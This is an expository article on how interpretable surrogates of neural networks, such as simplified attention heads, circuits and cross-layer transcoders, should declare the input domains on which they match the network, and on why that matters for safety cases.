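# Declared input domains and unqualified faithfulness claims for interpretable surrogates of neural networks

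## Two ways to say what a surrogate explains

An interpretable surrogate is a simpler model that people study in place of a neural network to understand the network. A neural network turns an input, such as an image, a sensor reading or text, into an output through layers of arithmetic. Training on data sets the numbers in that arithmetic, which may range from a few hundred to many billions. An engineer can learn almost nothing about how the network will treat a given input by reading these numbers one by one. A short list of rules, a small decision tree or a weighted sum is far easier to follow. If this simpler model gives the same answers as the network, the engineer can reason about it and apply the conclusions to the network.

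Researchers were already extracting decision trees from trained networks by 1995. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes the general method as choosing, from a class of readable models, the one that minimises the sum of two terms, one for departure from the network's outputs and one for complexity.

How far conclusions about a surrogate carry over to the network depends on where the two models agree. The people who build a surrogate can name the inputs on which it matches the network, which are its declared domain, or they can make an unqualified claim that it matches the network, without naming any inputs. The choice matters most when somebody wants to use the surrogate as evidence that the network is safe.

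### Fidelity to the network and accuracy about the world

Suppose an insurer uses a network to predict each customer's medical costs for the coming year, and a customer asks why her premium went up. The actuary cannot answer from the network's parameters, so he fits a surrogate to its predictions. The surrogate is a formula that adds a base amount, a fixed amount per year of age, and a surcharge for smoking. Its fidelity is how closely its outputs agree with the network's, by a stated measure on stated inputs. If the network predicts $9,000 for this customer and the formula predicts $8,800, they differ by $200. If her bills then come to $14,000, both predictions were poor, but the formula was still faithful to the network.

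Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, measured both fidelity and accuracy on a public dataset of medical insurance costs. Eshbaugh trained a small network on the costs, a linear surrogate on the network's predictions, and a plain linear model directly on the costs, then scored them with R². R² is the share of the variation in one set of numbers that another set accounts for, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than always guessing the mean. The surrogate scored 0.92 against the network but 0.67 against the true costs, which was lower than both the network (0.87) and the plain linear model (0.78).

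The size of that gap may partly reflect the data split or the training run. If both linear models are least-squares fits, scored on the data they were fitted to, the 0.11 difference between them can come only from the part of the network's error that a linear formula could have predicted. The network's total error on that scale is 0.13, and a well-trained network seldom leaves so much linearly predictable error. The distinction does not depend on the size of the gap.

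In a second experiment, on California house prices, Eshbaugh trained the models on the middle 80% of the income range and then tested them on the poorest and richest tenths as well. Fidelity was about 0.65 in both the middle band and the richest tenth, but the surrogate predicted real prices less accurately than the network in the middle band and more accurately in the richest tenth. Its typical error, in the dataset's units, was 0.199 higher than the network's in the middle band and 0.086 lower in the richest tenth. In the poorest tenth, fidelity fell to 0.29.

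Fidelity is the relevant measure for a question about the network's safety, because the network is what will act, mistakes included. A surrogate that corrected those mistakes would hide them from the engineer, who needs to see them. But the house-price experiment also gave the same pair of models a fidelity of 0.65 on one group of inputs and 0.29 on another. A fidelity figure therefore has no definite meaning unless the set of inputs is given along with the two models.

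### Naming the inputs

Write f for the network, g for the surrogate and D for the declared domain. The scoped claim is then

|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ δ for every x in D.

For every x in D, the surrogate and the network differ by at most δ. The tolerance δ is the largest difference that counts as agreement. An input on which the two differ by more than δ is a disagreement input. The actuary might claim agreement to within $500 for all non-smokers aged 20 to 60.

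Several recent papers define explanation in nearly this form. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) defines an explanation as a low-complexity model that approximates the network with high fidelity on a chosen region of the input space. The combinatorial-optimization survey distinguishes "empirical" surrogates, which must agree with the original model only on a finite list of cases, from "faithful" ones, for which g(x) equals f(x) at every x in the domain of interest. This definition of "faithful" is the scoped claim with δ set to zero.

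D can be a set or a distribution. If it is a set, the claim covers every member, however often it occurs and whoever sends it. If it is a distribution, which specifies how likely each input is, the claim is about an average or a rate, for example that the expected difference is at most a given amount, or that at most one input in a thousand is a disagreement input. An average can hide large individual errors. The mean difference between formula and network is $10 if they agree exactly for 999 customers and differ by $10,000 for the thousandth.

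A small domain makes a good surrogate easier to find. Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding surrogate explanations*, showed that moving from a global surrogate to a local one improves the available trade-offs between simplicity and fidelity. But a smaller domain reduces coverage, the share of inputs received in use that fall inside the declared domain. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) advises authors to report coverage along with the definition of the neighbourhood, and to flag the regions where a global surrogate is unreliable. However, it uses "coverage" to mean the fraction of test cases on which the local fit is acceptable.

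The inputs met in use can be quite different from those used for testing. This difference, called distribution shift, can lower fidelity as well as coverage. *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (2020) compared fidelity on training data with fidelity on shifted real-world data. Fidelity dropped by 13% to 19% for LIME and SHAP, two common methods of explaining individual predictions, and by 0% to 7% for the paper's own method, which builds explanations to withstand shifts.

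Some researchers now choose the domain based on coverage. The combinatorial-optimization survey describes work by Yajima and Matsui (2026), who shrink large ensembles of decision trees and require predictions to stay the same only within a region of plausible inputs. They calibrate the region's boundary so that it contains a chosen fraction of the data. This gives D an explicit boundary and a known coverage of past inputs, though its coverage of future inputs remains an assumption.

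### What an unqualified claim can mean

"The surrogate is faithful to the network" names no inputs, and readers can take it in at least three ways.

It may mean agreement on all inputs, so that D is the whole input space. Of the readings that concern outputs, this is the strongest and the hardest to establish. Even for decision trees, which are much easier to analyse than neural networks, the survey reports that deciding whether a single tree agrees everywhere with an ensemble of trees is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. A surrogate much simpler than the network will also tend to disagree with it on some inputs. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) says that a simple surrogate for a strongly nonlinear model may misrepresent it.

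The claim may instead mean agreement on average over the test data. Many published fidelity figures support only this. For example, *ExplainReduce* (2025) defines fidelity as the average loss between surrogate and model over a finite sample, so a lower value means closer agreement. The sample acts as the domain, and readers cannot tell where the figure applies unless they know how the researchers collected the sample.

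The claim may instead mean that the surrogate reaches its outputs by the same internal steps as the network (mechanistic faithfulness). People want this because it would give a reason to expect agreement on inputs that nobody has tried. Even perfect agreement on every input does not establish that the internal steps are the same.

### Explanations as answers to queries

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) presents a formal framework that fits all three readings. The title refers to a 2009 neuroscience study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Using the standard analysis of the time, they found that part of its brain "responded". The paper collects similar results from AI, where methods for explaining networks produce plausible explanations of networks with random parameters.

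In this frame an explanation is a surrogate that answers queries about a network. A query can be an ordinary one (what does the network output on inputs of this kind?) or an intervention (what would it output if somebody forced this internal unit to the value 1?). Researchers specify an interpretability task by making three choices:

- μ, a distribution over the queries that the explanation has to answer;
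- E, the class of admissible explanations, such as linear formulas or subsets of the network's components;
- d, a measure of the discrepancy between the surrogate's answer and the network's answer. (The paper writes D for this, a letter already in use here for the domain.)

The risk of an explanation e is its expected error over queries drawn from μ:

L(e) = E[ d(network's answer to q, e's answer to q) ], with q drawn from μ.

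The queries refer to a stated distribution of inputs, such as arithmetic prompts, that represents the behaviour to explain. Every claim in this framework must therefore specify a domain. The framework covers existing practice, including the accuracy of a small classifier trained on a network's internal activity and the usual test for a circuit (a subset of a network's components claimed to produce a particular behaviour). Each corresponds to a different choice of μ, E and d.

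The paper's smallest example shows how the "same mechanism" reading can differ from the other two. A toy network receives a bit X, copies it to two internal units A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1, so its output always equals X. A circuit that keeps A and holds B at 0 also outputs X, as does one that keeps B and holds A at 0. A researcher who asks only about ordinary inputs therefore has no reason to prefer one circuit to another, and choosing the smallest doesn't help because two of them tie. Interventions can distinguish them. Forcing A to 1 while X is 0 makes the network output 1, but the circuit that keeps only B outputs 0. Once μ includes interventions of this sort on both units, only the circuit that keeps both still matches the network.

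When at least one admissible explanation answers every query exactly, narrowing the declared domain by removing queries from μ can enlarge the set of perfect explanations but cannot shrink it. A narrower domain makes a simple surrogate easier to find, as Poyiadzi and colleagues showed, but it can also leave more rival surrogates that fit equally well. This does not weaken an argument that uses only the outputs inside D, but it may greatly weaken one that appeals to the mechanism.

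The paper also calls for a baseline. In one of its experiments, small classifiers predict the sentiment of film reviews from the internal activity of BERT, a language model from 2018. The classifiers beat random guessing by a wide margin at every layer. But when the experimenters repeated the procedure on 100 copies of BERT with randomised parameters, the real model's results were not statistically distinguishable from the random copies' at any layer. Without such a comparison, a high score is weak evidence of what the network learned in training.

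The paper recommends that authors be able to state μ, E and d, and that they report the remaining error, its uncertainty and the scope of the claim. A researcher can still choose a task on which a favoured explanation performs best, but this disclosure at least lets readers see the choice. The paper also excludes systems with no fixed input distribution, which is a serious limitation for any product open to the public.

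Because the risk L is an expectation, a low value can hide large differences on some inputs unless the researcher chooses d carefully. If the queries are ordinary inputs, and d is 1 when the surrogate and the network differ by more than δ and 0 otherwise, then L is the probability of meeting a disagreement input, which a safety engineer can use.

### From the surrogate to a safety argument

A safety argument is a structured case, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Engineers usually call the document containing it a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965 and quotes a standard definition under which the system must be safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl,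 Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objectives state what counts as safe enough. In the paper's example, the yearly probability of an event that kills at least a thousand people must be below one in ten million. The arguments connect the objectives to the evidence, and the scope states the conditions under which the safety case is valid.

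When a surrogate is used as evidence in a safety case, a reviewer has to compare the scope of the argument with the surrogate's domain, which is impossible if the claim is unqualified. Engineers of vehicles and aircraft already write down such conditions as an operational design domain. The comparison also has to be repeated, because a domain declared at release can go out of date, just as a safety case can. Feakins and colleagues criticise AI developers for treating the safety case as a justification written around the moment of release, when in older industries it accompanies a system from early development until decommissioning.

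The link between surrogate and network can be made exact. Suppose the output is a number, such as a drug dose, and any output above a limit c is unsafe. Suppose also that the network's output f(x) is unsafe for some input x met in use. There are three possibilities. The input may lie outside D, where the surrogate's makers have promised nothing. It may lie inside D and be a disagreement input. Or it may lie inside D and the two models agree to within δ. In this last case, the surrogate's output g(x) is above c − δ, so it is either unsafe or within δ of the limit. With a limit of 10 units and a tolerance of 0.5, g(x) would be above 9.5.

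No other case exists. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities (the union bound), whether or not the events are independent. So

P(f(x) is unsafe) ≤ P(x is outside D)
  + P(x is in D and f and g differ by more than δ)
  + P(x is in D and g(x) is unsafe or within δ of unsafe).

All these probabilities refer to the inputs met in use. The first term is one minus the coverage. Testing or proof has to control the second. Interpretability helps with the third. Because g is simple, an engineer may be able to show by direct analysis that g stays more than δ below the limit everywhere in D, which makes the term zero.

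Shrinking D can only lower the last two terms and raise the first, while a larger tolerance lowers the second and raises the third. Saying only that the surrogate is faithful leaves out the first term. If "faithful" refers to an average over test data, the second term is missing too, because the average has to be converted into a rate of disagreement. The resulting bound is often weak. Eshbaugh's insurance surrogate has an R² of 0.92, so the mean squared difference between its predictions and the network's is 8% of the variance of the network's outputs. From that figure alone, Markov's inequality shows only that the two predictions differ by at least one standard deviation of the network's outputs for no more than 8% of customers. That bound is useless for most safety purposes, although most papers would count an R² of 0.92 as high fidelity.

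Control engineers use a similar construction for physical systems. In *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift*, Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh (2024) start with a simulator of a machine whose equations are unavailable. They train a surrogate on simulated runs, compute every state the surrogate can reach, and enlarge this set by a margin for the surrogate's error. To set the margin, they sort the errors observed on fresh simulated runs and choose one high enough that the error on the next run stays below it with a required probability. If the enlarged set contains no unsafe state, the real machine is safe with at least that probability. Unlike in interpretability, the neural network is the surrogate and the object of study is a machine, but the inference from the surrogate to the system it approximates is the same. *PCA-DDReach* (2025)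 builds on this method, and *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) applies a related one to learned controllers.

### A worked example

A team can bound the second term by sampling. Suppose it draws 10,000 inputs independently from its test distribution, all inside D, runs both models on each, and finds no disagreement. If the true rate of disagreement were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)^10,000, which falls below 5% once p exceeds about 3/10,000. The team can therefore state, with 95% confidence, that the rate is at most 0.03%. For a system that receives a million inputs a day, this allows up to 300 disagreement inputs daily. Lowering the bound to one a day would take about three million samples with no disagreement. The calculation also assumes that the team did not use the same samples to build the surrogate.

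Now suppose that the inputs shift. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities of any one event under them. It is 0.1, for instance, when a tenth of the traffic starts to come from a group of users who were absent from the tests. The probability that the surrogate and the network disagree can then rise by as much as 0.1, so the bound goes from 0.03% to about 10%, or some 100,000 inputs a day. This worst case would occur only if the surrogate failed on practically all of the new traffic, but the test data cannot rule it out. Further samples from the old distribution reduce the 0.03% but not the 10%. Similarly, the method of Hashemi and colleagues cannot certify any failure rate of τ or less when the total variation distance between simulator and reality may be as large as τ.

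If somebody has proved that f and g agree to within δ on every input in D, the second term is zero under any distribution, so a shift that only moves inputs around inside D changes nothing. The proof doesn't affect the first term. If 0.5% of inputs fall outside D, then 5,000 inputs a day are uncovered, many more than the 300 that the sampling team had to allow for before the shift. The network may handle all 5,000 safely, but the surrogate provides no evidence either way.

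The 5,000 have one practical advantage over the 300, which is that they are easier to detect. When D has a clear boundary, software can check whether each input belongs to D before the network acts on it, and counting the inputs that fail measures coverage directly. Disagreements inside D show up only if the operator runs the surrogate alongside the network and compares their outputs on every input. The proof inside D stays valid when a shift carries inputs across the boundary, but it gives no protection against that shift. If the distance of 0.1 consists entirely of new traffic from outside D, the uncovered share rises from 0.5% to as much as 10.5%.

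## Simplified transformers for bracket matching and code completion

The worked example took the boundary of D as given. For a surrogate of a real network, researchers have to find out by experiment where agreement ends. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, did this for small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. They simplified one part of each network with existing interpretability methods, then compared the predictions of the simplified and original versions on test sets that differed from the training data in known ways.

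### A language made of brackets

Most of the experiments use a Dyck language, in which a sentence is a string of correctly matched brackets. For example, ([])[] is a sentence and ([)] is not. The nesting depth at any point is the number of brackets opened so far minus the number closed. The paper's version has 20 bracket types and a maximum depth of 10. A network reads the string from left to right and predicts the next symbol. If that symbol is a closing bracket, it must match the most recent unmatched opening bracket, which may be far back in the string.

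Friedman and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on 200,000 random sentences, and repeated the training from three random starting points. They scored only closing brackets at least ten positions after their partners. Each test set held 20,000 sentences, which they sorted by structure, meaning the pattern of opening and closing brackets regardless of type. The test sets were:

- seen structures, where the pattern occurs in the training data but with other bracket types;
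- unseen structures, in one set of sentences up to 32 symbols long and another of longer sentences;
- unseen depths, where the nesting goes beyond the training limit.

The original networks were almost perfect on unseen structures and about 75% accurate on unseen depths.

### Three ways to simplify an attention head

Each layer of these networks has one attention head, the component that brings in information from earlier positions. At every position, the head computes a query and a key, each a vector of 32 numbers. It scores each earlier position by the dot product of the current query with that position's key. It then converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1 and passes on the weighted average of the information at those positions.

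The trained networks resemble an algorithm that Yao and colleagues wrote by hand in 2021. The first-layer head spreads its attention broadly, which is enough to compute the nesting depth at each position. The second-layer head uses the depth to put most of its attention on the most recent unmatched opening bracket. Friedman and colleagues simplified the second-layer head in three ways.

They collected the keys and queries from 1,000 training sentences and computed a singular value decomposition, which orders directions by how much of the vectors' overall size each accounts for. They then projected the keys and queries onto the first r directions. If P is this projection, the score q·k becomes (Pq)·(Pk). With r = 4, a researcher can plot everything the head uses in a few charts.

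Clustering groups the same sample of keys and queries separately, then replaces every key or query with the centre of its nearest group. The head then reduces to a table that shows which groups of keys receive the weight for each group of queries.

One-hot attention gives weight 1 to the highest-scoring position and 0 to all others. Unlike projection and clustering, it requires no data sample.

The rest of the network was unchanged, so each surrogate was a complete network that could make its own predictions. The experimenters measured how far each surrogate's attention weights diverged from the original's and how often the two networks made the same final prediction.

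### Where the agreement ended

On seen structures, a four-dimensional version of the network matched the original's predictions almost 100% of the time. On unseen structures, the original stayed almost perfect, but the four-dimensional version often made different predictions. Clustering produced a similar gap. An engineer who studied either surrogate would have expected the network to make mistakes that it does not make.

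A bracket and its partner always lie an odd number of positions apart, so it is useful to know whether a depth is odd or even, and the leading directions strongly encode this. On the shorter unseen structures, the simplified heads tended to pick a position that was too early by an even number of places. These errors indicate that the simplification kept the odd-even distinction but blurred the exact depth. An eight-dimensional version also did poorly at the unseen depths 11 and 12, where the original still succeeded.

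One-hot attention, by contrast, matched the original network on both seen and unseen structures. It diverged only on unseen depths, where it was slightly more accurate. In many of those cases, the original gave its largest weight to the correct bracket but gave other positions enough weight to make its answer wrong. One-hot attention removes that extra weight. This kind of error is worse for a safety argument because the surrogate answers correctly where the network fails.

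The second task was predicting the next character of code. Friedman and colleagues trained networks with four layers and four heads per layer on about 200,000 Java functions with brackets nested at most three deep. They tested the networks on new Java functions, on Java with deeper nesting, and on JavaScript, PHP and Go. They projected the keys and queries of one head at a time and counted how often the prediction stayed the same, using only characters that the original network had predicted correctly. Agreement was consistently higher on Java than on the unseen languages. Deeper nesting in Java made no discernible difference.

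Agreement varied widely around these averages, depending on the head and the kind of character. For characters in a word that had already appeared in the function, simplifying one head to 16 dimensions cut agreement to 75% on Java and to as low as 61% on unseen languages. This head seems to be an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and promotes whatever came next. The gap between languages was smaller for spaces and Java keywords, perhaps because the neighbouring characters are usually enough to predict them.

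Each result would have supported a scoped claim about average agreement:

| Surrogate | Claim that the tests support | Tested inputs outside the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Bracket network, second head reduced to four dimensions | Almost always the same prediction on sentences of at most 30 symbols whose structure occurs in the training data | Unseen structures, unseen depths |
| Bracket network, one-hot second head | Almost always the same prediction on sentences nested up to 10 deep, whatever their structure | Unseen depths |
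| Code network, one head projected | About the same average agreement on deeply nested Java as on other Java, for characters that the original predicts correctly | JavaScript, PHP and Go |

### Why "out of distribution" is too coarse

Friedman and colleagues conclude that simplified models are less faithful "out of distribution", meaning on inputs unlike the training data. This is too vague to set the boundary of a declared domain. One-hot attention was faithful on unseen structures but not on unseen depths, so a team that tested only one of these would have reached a conclusion about out-of-distribution faithfulness that depended on which one it chose. Depth mattered in the bracket language but hardly at all, on average, in Java. They suggest this may be because bracket type in human-written code is correlated with other features of the context. Even in Java, the effect of depth depends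 on what the network is predicting, because agreement on closing brackets alone was lower at deeper nesting.

The four-dimensional surrogate also failed on ordinary samples from the training distribution, which is more serious than failing on unusual ones. Sixteen pairs of brackets can form about 35 million structures within the depth limit, so a new sentence from the generator that produced the 200,000 training sentences will nearly always have an unseen structure. Friedman and colleagues checked a test set of such sentences and found almost the same results as for the long unseen structures. The paper's "in-distribution" set contains only sentences short enough for their structures to recur. Readers would have seen this failure if the paper had defined the domain by length, structure and depth instead of labeling it "in distribution".

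### Explanations and limits

Friedman and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that they fitted the projections and clusters to a sample of training data and so lost features absent from that sample. If so, fitting to a broader sample should help. (The same concern applies to transcoders, wide layers trained to imitate a network's own layers in a more readable form, when they are used on text unlike their training text.) The other is that some features matter a great deal to the output but account for little of the variation between vectors, so they are dropped even when the sample contains them. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) demonstrate this on a small scale in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*. They could identify an easy feature perfectly from only two principal components of a network's internal vectors, but accuracy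 on a harder feature stayed at chance until they kept at least four.

The check on fresh sentences from the training distribution favours the weak-features explanation, at least for unseen structures, because the gap remained even though the fitting sample came from the same distribution. For unseen depths, the sample probably does matter, because it contained no bracket deeper than 10. Neither explanation applies to one-hot attention, which uses no sample and discards no directions. It did well at greater depths because the correct algorithm for bracket matching attends to a single position.

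The networks were tiny compared with deployed systems, and the experiments altered one component at a time. The paper suggests that simplifying a whole circuit at once could produce larger gaps. On SCAN, a dataset of instructions such as "turn thrice" that the network translates into commands, there was no discernible gap when a familiar verb appeared in new combinations, and a small one when the sequences were longer than in training.

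### Worst cases within a single task

All of these figures are averages over a test set. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the inputs on which each surrogate did worst within the task it was built for. Their surrogates were three published circuits. The circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) is supposed to explain how GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters, completes sentences like "Ann and Bob went to the shop. Bob gave a book to" with "Ann". The greater-than circuit concerns the same model and sentences in which a war or a voyage lasts from one year to a later one. The docstring circuit comes from a four-layer model that fills in the next parameter name in a Python function's documentation.

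A circuit cannot run alone because its components depend on signals from the rest of the network. The experimenters therefore ran the network on the sentence of interest and replaced every signal outside the circuit with the corresponding one from a second, "corrupted" input. In the original studies, this input was closely matched to the first. For IOI, the names differed but the place and object were the same.

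The comparison between the full network's output and the circuit's uses KL divergence. If P(t) and Q(t) are the probabilities that the network and the circuit give to a word t, the divergence is the sum of P(t) ln(P(t)/Q(t)) over all words. It is zero when the outputs are identical. When the network is certain of one word, the divergence is −ln Q(t) for that word, so a value of 0.59 means that the circuit gives the word a probability of about 55%, and 8.83 means about one in 7,000.

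For each circuit they sampled a million pairs of inputs with the original matching, and another million in which any corrupted input could go with any sentence:

| Circuit | Mean, matched | 99th percentile, matched | Largest found, matched | Mean, any pairing | Largest found, any pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 | 5.15 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 | 3.91 | 12.07 |
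| Greater-than | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 2.09 | 5.31 |

Even within one task, the worst case can be far from the average. On indirect object identification (IOI), the largest divergence between the circuit and the full network is about 15 times the mean and over 15 standard deviations above it. The sentences that produce such large divergences look ordinary. In one of them, Stephen and Jacob have fun at a house and Jacob gives somebody a necklace. The full network predicts "Stephen", while the circuit confidently predicts "Jacob".

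Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso noticed that many of the worst IOI sentences mention a kiss or a necklace, and suggested that parts of the network outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. The pattern is partial, since four of the ten worst cases under free pairing involve a basketball. They could not confirm any general explanation for the docstring circuit. The greater-than circuit did much better on the test. Its most likely answer matched the network's in all ten of the worst cases under free pairing.

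Free pairing raises even the average for IOI to 5.15, at which point the circuit barely resembles the network. The authors defend the harsher test by arguing that the published account of the IOI circuit gives no role to the place or the object, so changing them should not matter. Whichever test is fairer, a claim about a circuit has to specify both the inputs and what replaces the rest of the network. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared seven earlier studies, found that no two had used the same procedure, and showed that seemingly minor changes in procedure can alter the scores substantially.

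Sampling can bound a percentile of the divergence. The method draws n independent pairs, sorts their divergences, and takes the value at rank (p + ε)n, rounded up, where p is the desired percentile as a fraction and ε is a safety margin. This value is too low only if at least that many draws fell below the true percentile, and the binomial distribution gives the probability of that. For the 99th percentile with a margin of 0.005, 1,049 draws are enough for 95% confidence. The three-part risk bound needs a bound of this form. With the tolerance set at 2.49, about 1% of matched IOI pairs are disagreements. The largest value among a million samples is 8.83, but this does not bound the true maximum, and a deliberate search may find a larger value.

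A mean gives a much weaker guarantee for any particular group of inputs. If a group makes up a share s of the distribution, its average can be as high as the overall average divided by s. The IOI sentences use eight objects with equal probability, so the average for sentences about a necklace could in principle be eight times the overall average. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) nevertheless claims that a circuit faithful on a task distribution is faithful on any subset of it, within the same tolerance. That would follow if faithfulness meant agreement on every input, but the paper defines it by performance on prompts sampled from the distribution.

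Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, argue that extreme scores on single prompts are "largely benign". The usual faithfulness score divides the circuit's effect on the output by the full network's effect, so when the network's effect is close to zero, a small absolute difference produces an enormous score. They confirmed this on GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, another small language model. This is a good objection to ratios measured prompt by prompt, but it doesn't account for the IOI failures, because KL divergence has no such denominator and the circuit in those cases outputs the wrong person's name.

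### Tests on larger models

No published work appears to repeat the projection and clustering experiments on a large language model. The closest later work tests circuits. It supports the general finding that agreement on one set of inputs often fails to carry over to a neighbouring set, though not for every task.

*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024), an early follow-up that also used GPT-2 small, added a sentence to the IOI prompts so that both names occurred twice. This should defeat the algorithm that the circuit is said to implement. The paper measured performance as the log probability of the right name minus that of the wrong one. The full network's score fell from 3.48 to 2.12, but the circuit's fell only from 3.12 to 2.72. When the right name occurred three times, the network scored 1.23 and the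 circuit 3.17. As with one-hot attention, the surrogate outperformed the network outside the surrogate's original domain. This happened because the test procedure had cut off the paths through which the extra mentions of the name would have confused the circuit.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, included two much larger models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They wrote variants of four tasks, changing the syntax, complexity or subject matter but not the task itself. They found a circuit for each variant, then tested whether it did about as well on a second variant as that variant's own circuit. Of 136 pairs of variants, 43 passed in both directions, 86 in one direction only, and 7 in neither. In one task, the prompt lists objects and the boxes that hold them, and the model has to name the contents of one box. A circuit found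 in Qwen with questions about the first object scored 0.93 on such questions, where 1 is a perfect match, but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. By contrast, all nine pairs passed in both directions on a task that involved continuing a repeated sequence.

Rai and colleagues also found a circuit using an equal mixture of addition problems and box questions. It scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, although circuits found on either task alone did badly on the other. Nearly all of its connections came from one or both of the single-task circuits. A surrogate can therefore score well on a broad domain while merging several mechanisms, which matters if the score is taken as evidence of mechanistic faithfulness. Wu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about phrasing. In GPT-2 small, the circuits for subject-verb agreement fell into two groups according to the sentence template, with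 almost no overlap between the groups. They doubt that a complete circuit for a task can be found, because nobody can list every template.

Choosing the candidate with the best faithfulness score does not reliably solve the problem. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares equal-sized circuits produced by the same automated method and reports cases in which the circuit with the better faithfulness score behaves worse on held-out inputs.

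## Replacement models that explain one prompt at a time

A circuit keeps some of a network's own components and cuts off the rest, whereas a transcoder is a new component trained to do the job of an old one in a more interpretable way. The old component is usually a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), the part of a transformer layer that processes each position separately after attention. An MLP's neurons are hard to interpret because many of them respond to several unrelated things. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) used transcoders to describe how circuits in language models behave regardless of the input. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published an extension of this method that explains one prompt at a time.

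### Building a cross-layer transcoder

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) studies a small 18-layer language model and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. Both process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token has a vector, called the residual stream, which every layer takes as input and adds its output to.

A cross-layer transcoder has a large set of features at each layer. A feature is a unit that stays at zero on most inputs and ideally becomes active for one recognisable thing, such as the word "digital". It reads the residual stream at its own layer and helps to reconstruct the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. At layer 3, for example:

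a₃ = JumpReLU(R₃x₃)
ŷ₃ = W₁₃a₁ + W₂₃a₂ + W₃₃a₃

Here x₃ is the residual stream that the MLP reads, R₃ holds the features' reading weights, and a₃ lists their activations. JumpReLU sets any value below a learned threshold to zero. W₁₃ holds the weights with which features at layer 1 write to the output of layer 3, and W₂₃ and W₃₃ do the same for features at layers 2 and 3. The result, ŷ₃, estimates the MLP's real output, y₃.

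Training minimises the sum of two terms:

Σ ‖ŷ − y‖² over all layers, plus λ Σ tanh(c · ‖wᵢ‖ · aᵢ) over all features.

The first term is the reconstruction error. In the second, aᵢ is the activity of feature i, wᵢ is all its writing weights concatenated, and λ and c are constants. The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so this term roughly counts the active features and pushes the transcoder to use few of them for each token.

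The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest one for Haiku had 30 million features, with 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%.

### The full replacement model

Ameisen and colleagues then ran the network with every MLP output replaced by the transcoder's estimate and attention computed as usual. They call this the replacement model. With the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of the test prompts.

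That figure has a declared domain. The prompts were a random sample of text similar to the training data, restricted to cases in which the original network predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Excluding the easy tokens probably lowered the score. But the restriction also excluded every token that the network got wrong, so the figure doesn't show whether the replacement model reproduces the network's mistakes. If agreement means the same most likely token, the two models disagree on half of the inputs in this domain. The figure supports only the claim that they agree about half the time on text of this kind, which is not enough for any safety argument.

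Agreement is low partly because errors compound. The transcoder was trained on inputs from the original network, but in the replacement model each layer's error changes the residual stream, so later features receive unfamiliar vectors. The surrogate's own errors thus cause a distribution shift, even on ordinary text. *DifFRACT* (2026) describes the same problem in FLUX.1[schnell], an image generator. Its transcoders for the image part of the network had normalised errors between 0.04 and 0.30 in a single block, but such errors can accumulate over 16 layers and four rounds of processing until the generated picture is substantially different. Scores for single blocks therefore do not show that the transcoders can replace the original components all at once.

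### The local replacement model

To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a second surrogate, the local replacement model. They run the original network on the prompt, record its attention weights and the numbers by which it rescales the residual stream at each layer, and freeze both at those values in the local model. They also record the transcoder's error, e = y − ŷ, at every layer and token, and add it back as a constant. Since ŷ + e = y at every step, the local model exactly reproduces the network's internal activity and output on that prompt.

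In the notation of the scoped claim, D contains a single prompt and δ is zero. This match is guaranteed by construction, so it provides no evidence that the transcoder is good. A transcoder with random weights would also match perfectly, because the recorded errors would correct whatever it got wrong.

With attention and rescaling frozen, the input to each feature is a weighted sum of contributions from earlier features, the prompt's tokens and the error terms. Researchers can draw these contributions as a graph of the computation and measure how much of the influence on the output comes from the prompt through features rather than from unexplained errors. On one example prompt, this share was 0.61, compared with 0.37 for the same number of features in ordinary transcoders, each confined to one layer.

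The graph describes the local model, so Ameisen and colleagues tested it by changing features in the original network. In one case, Haiku completes "36+59=" with "95". The graph contains one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. When they reversed the features for a final 6, the network answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place and kept the tens digit. When they reversed the features for a final 9, it answered 91, although adding 6 to 6 in the same way would give 92.

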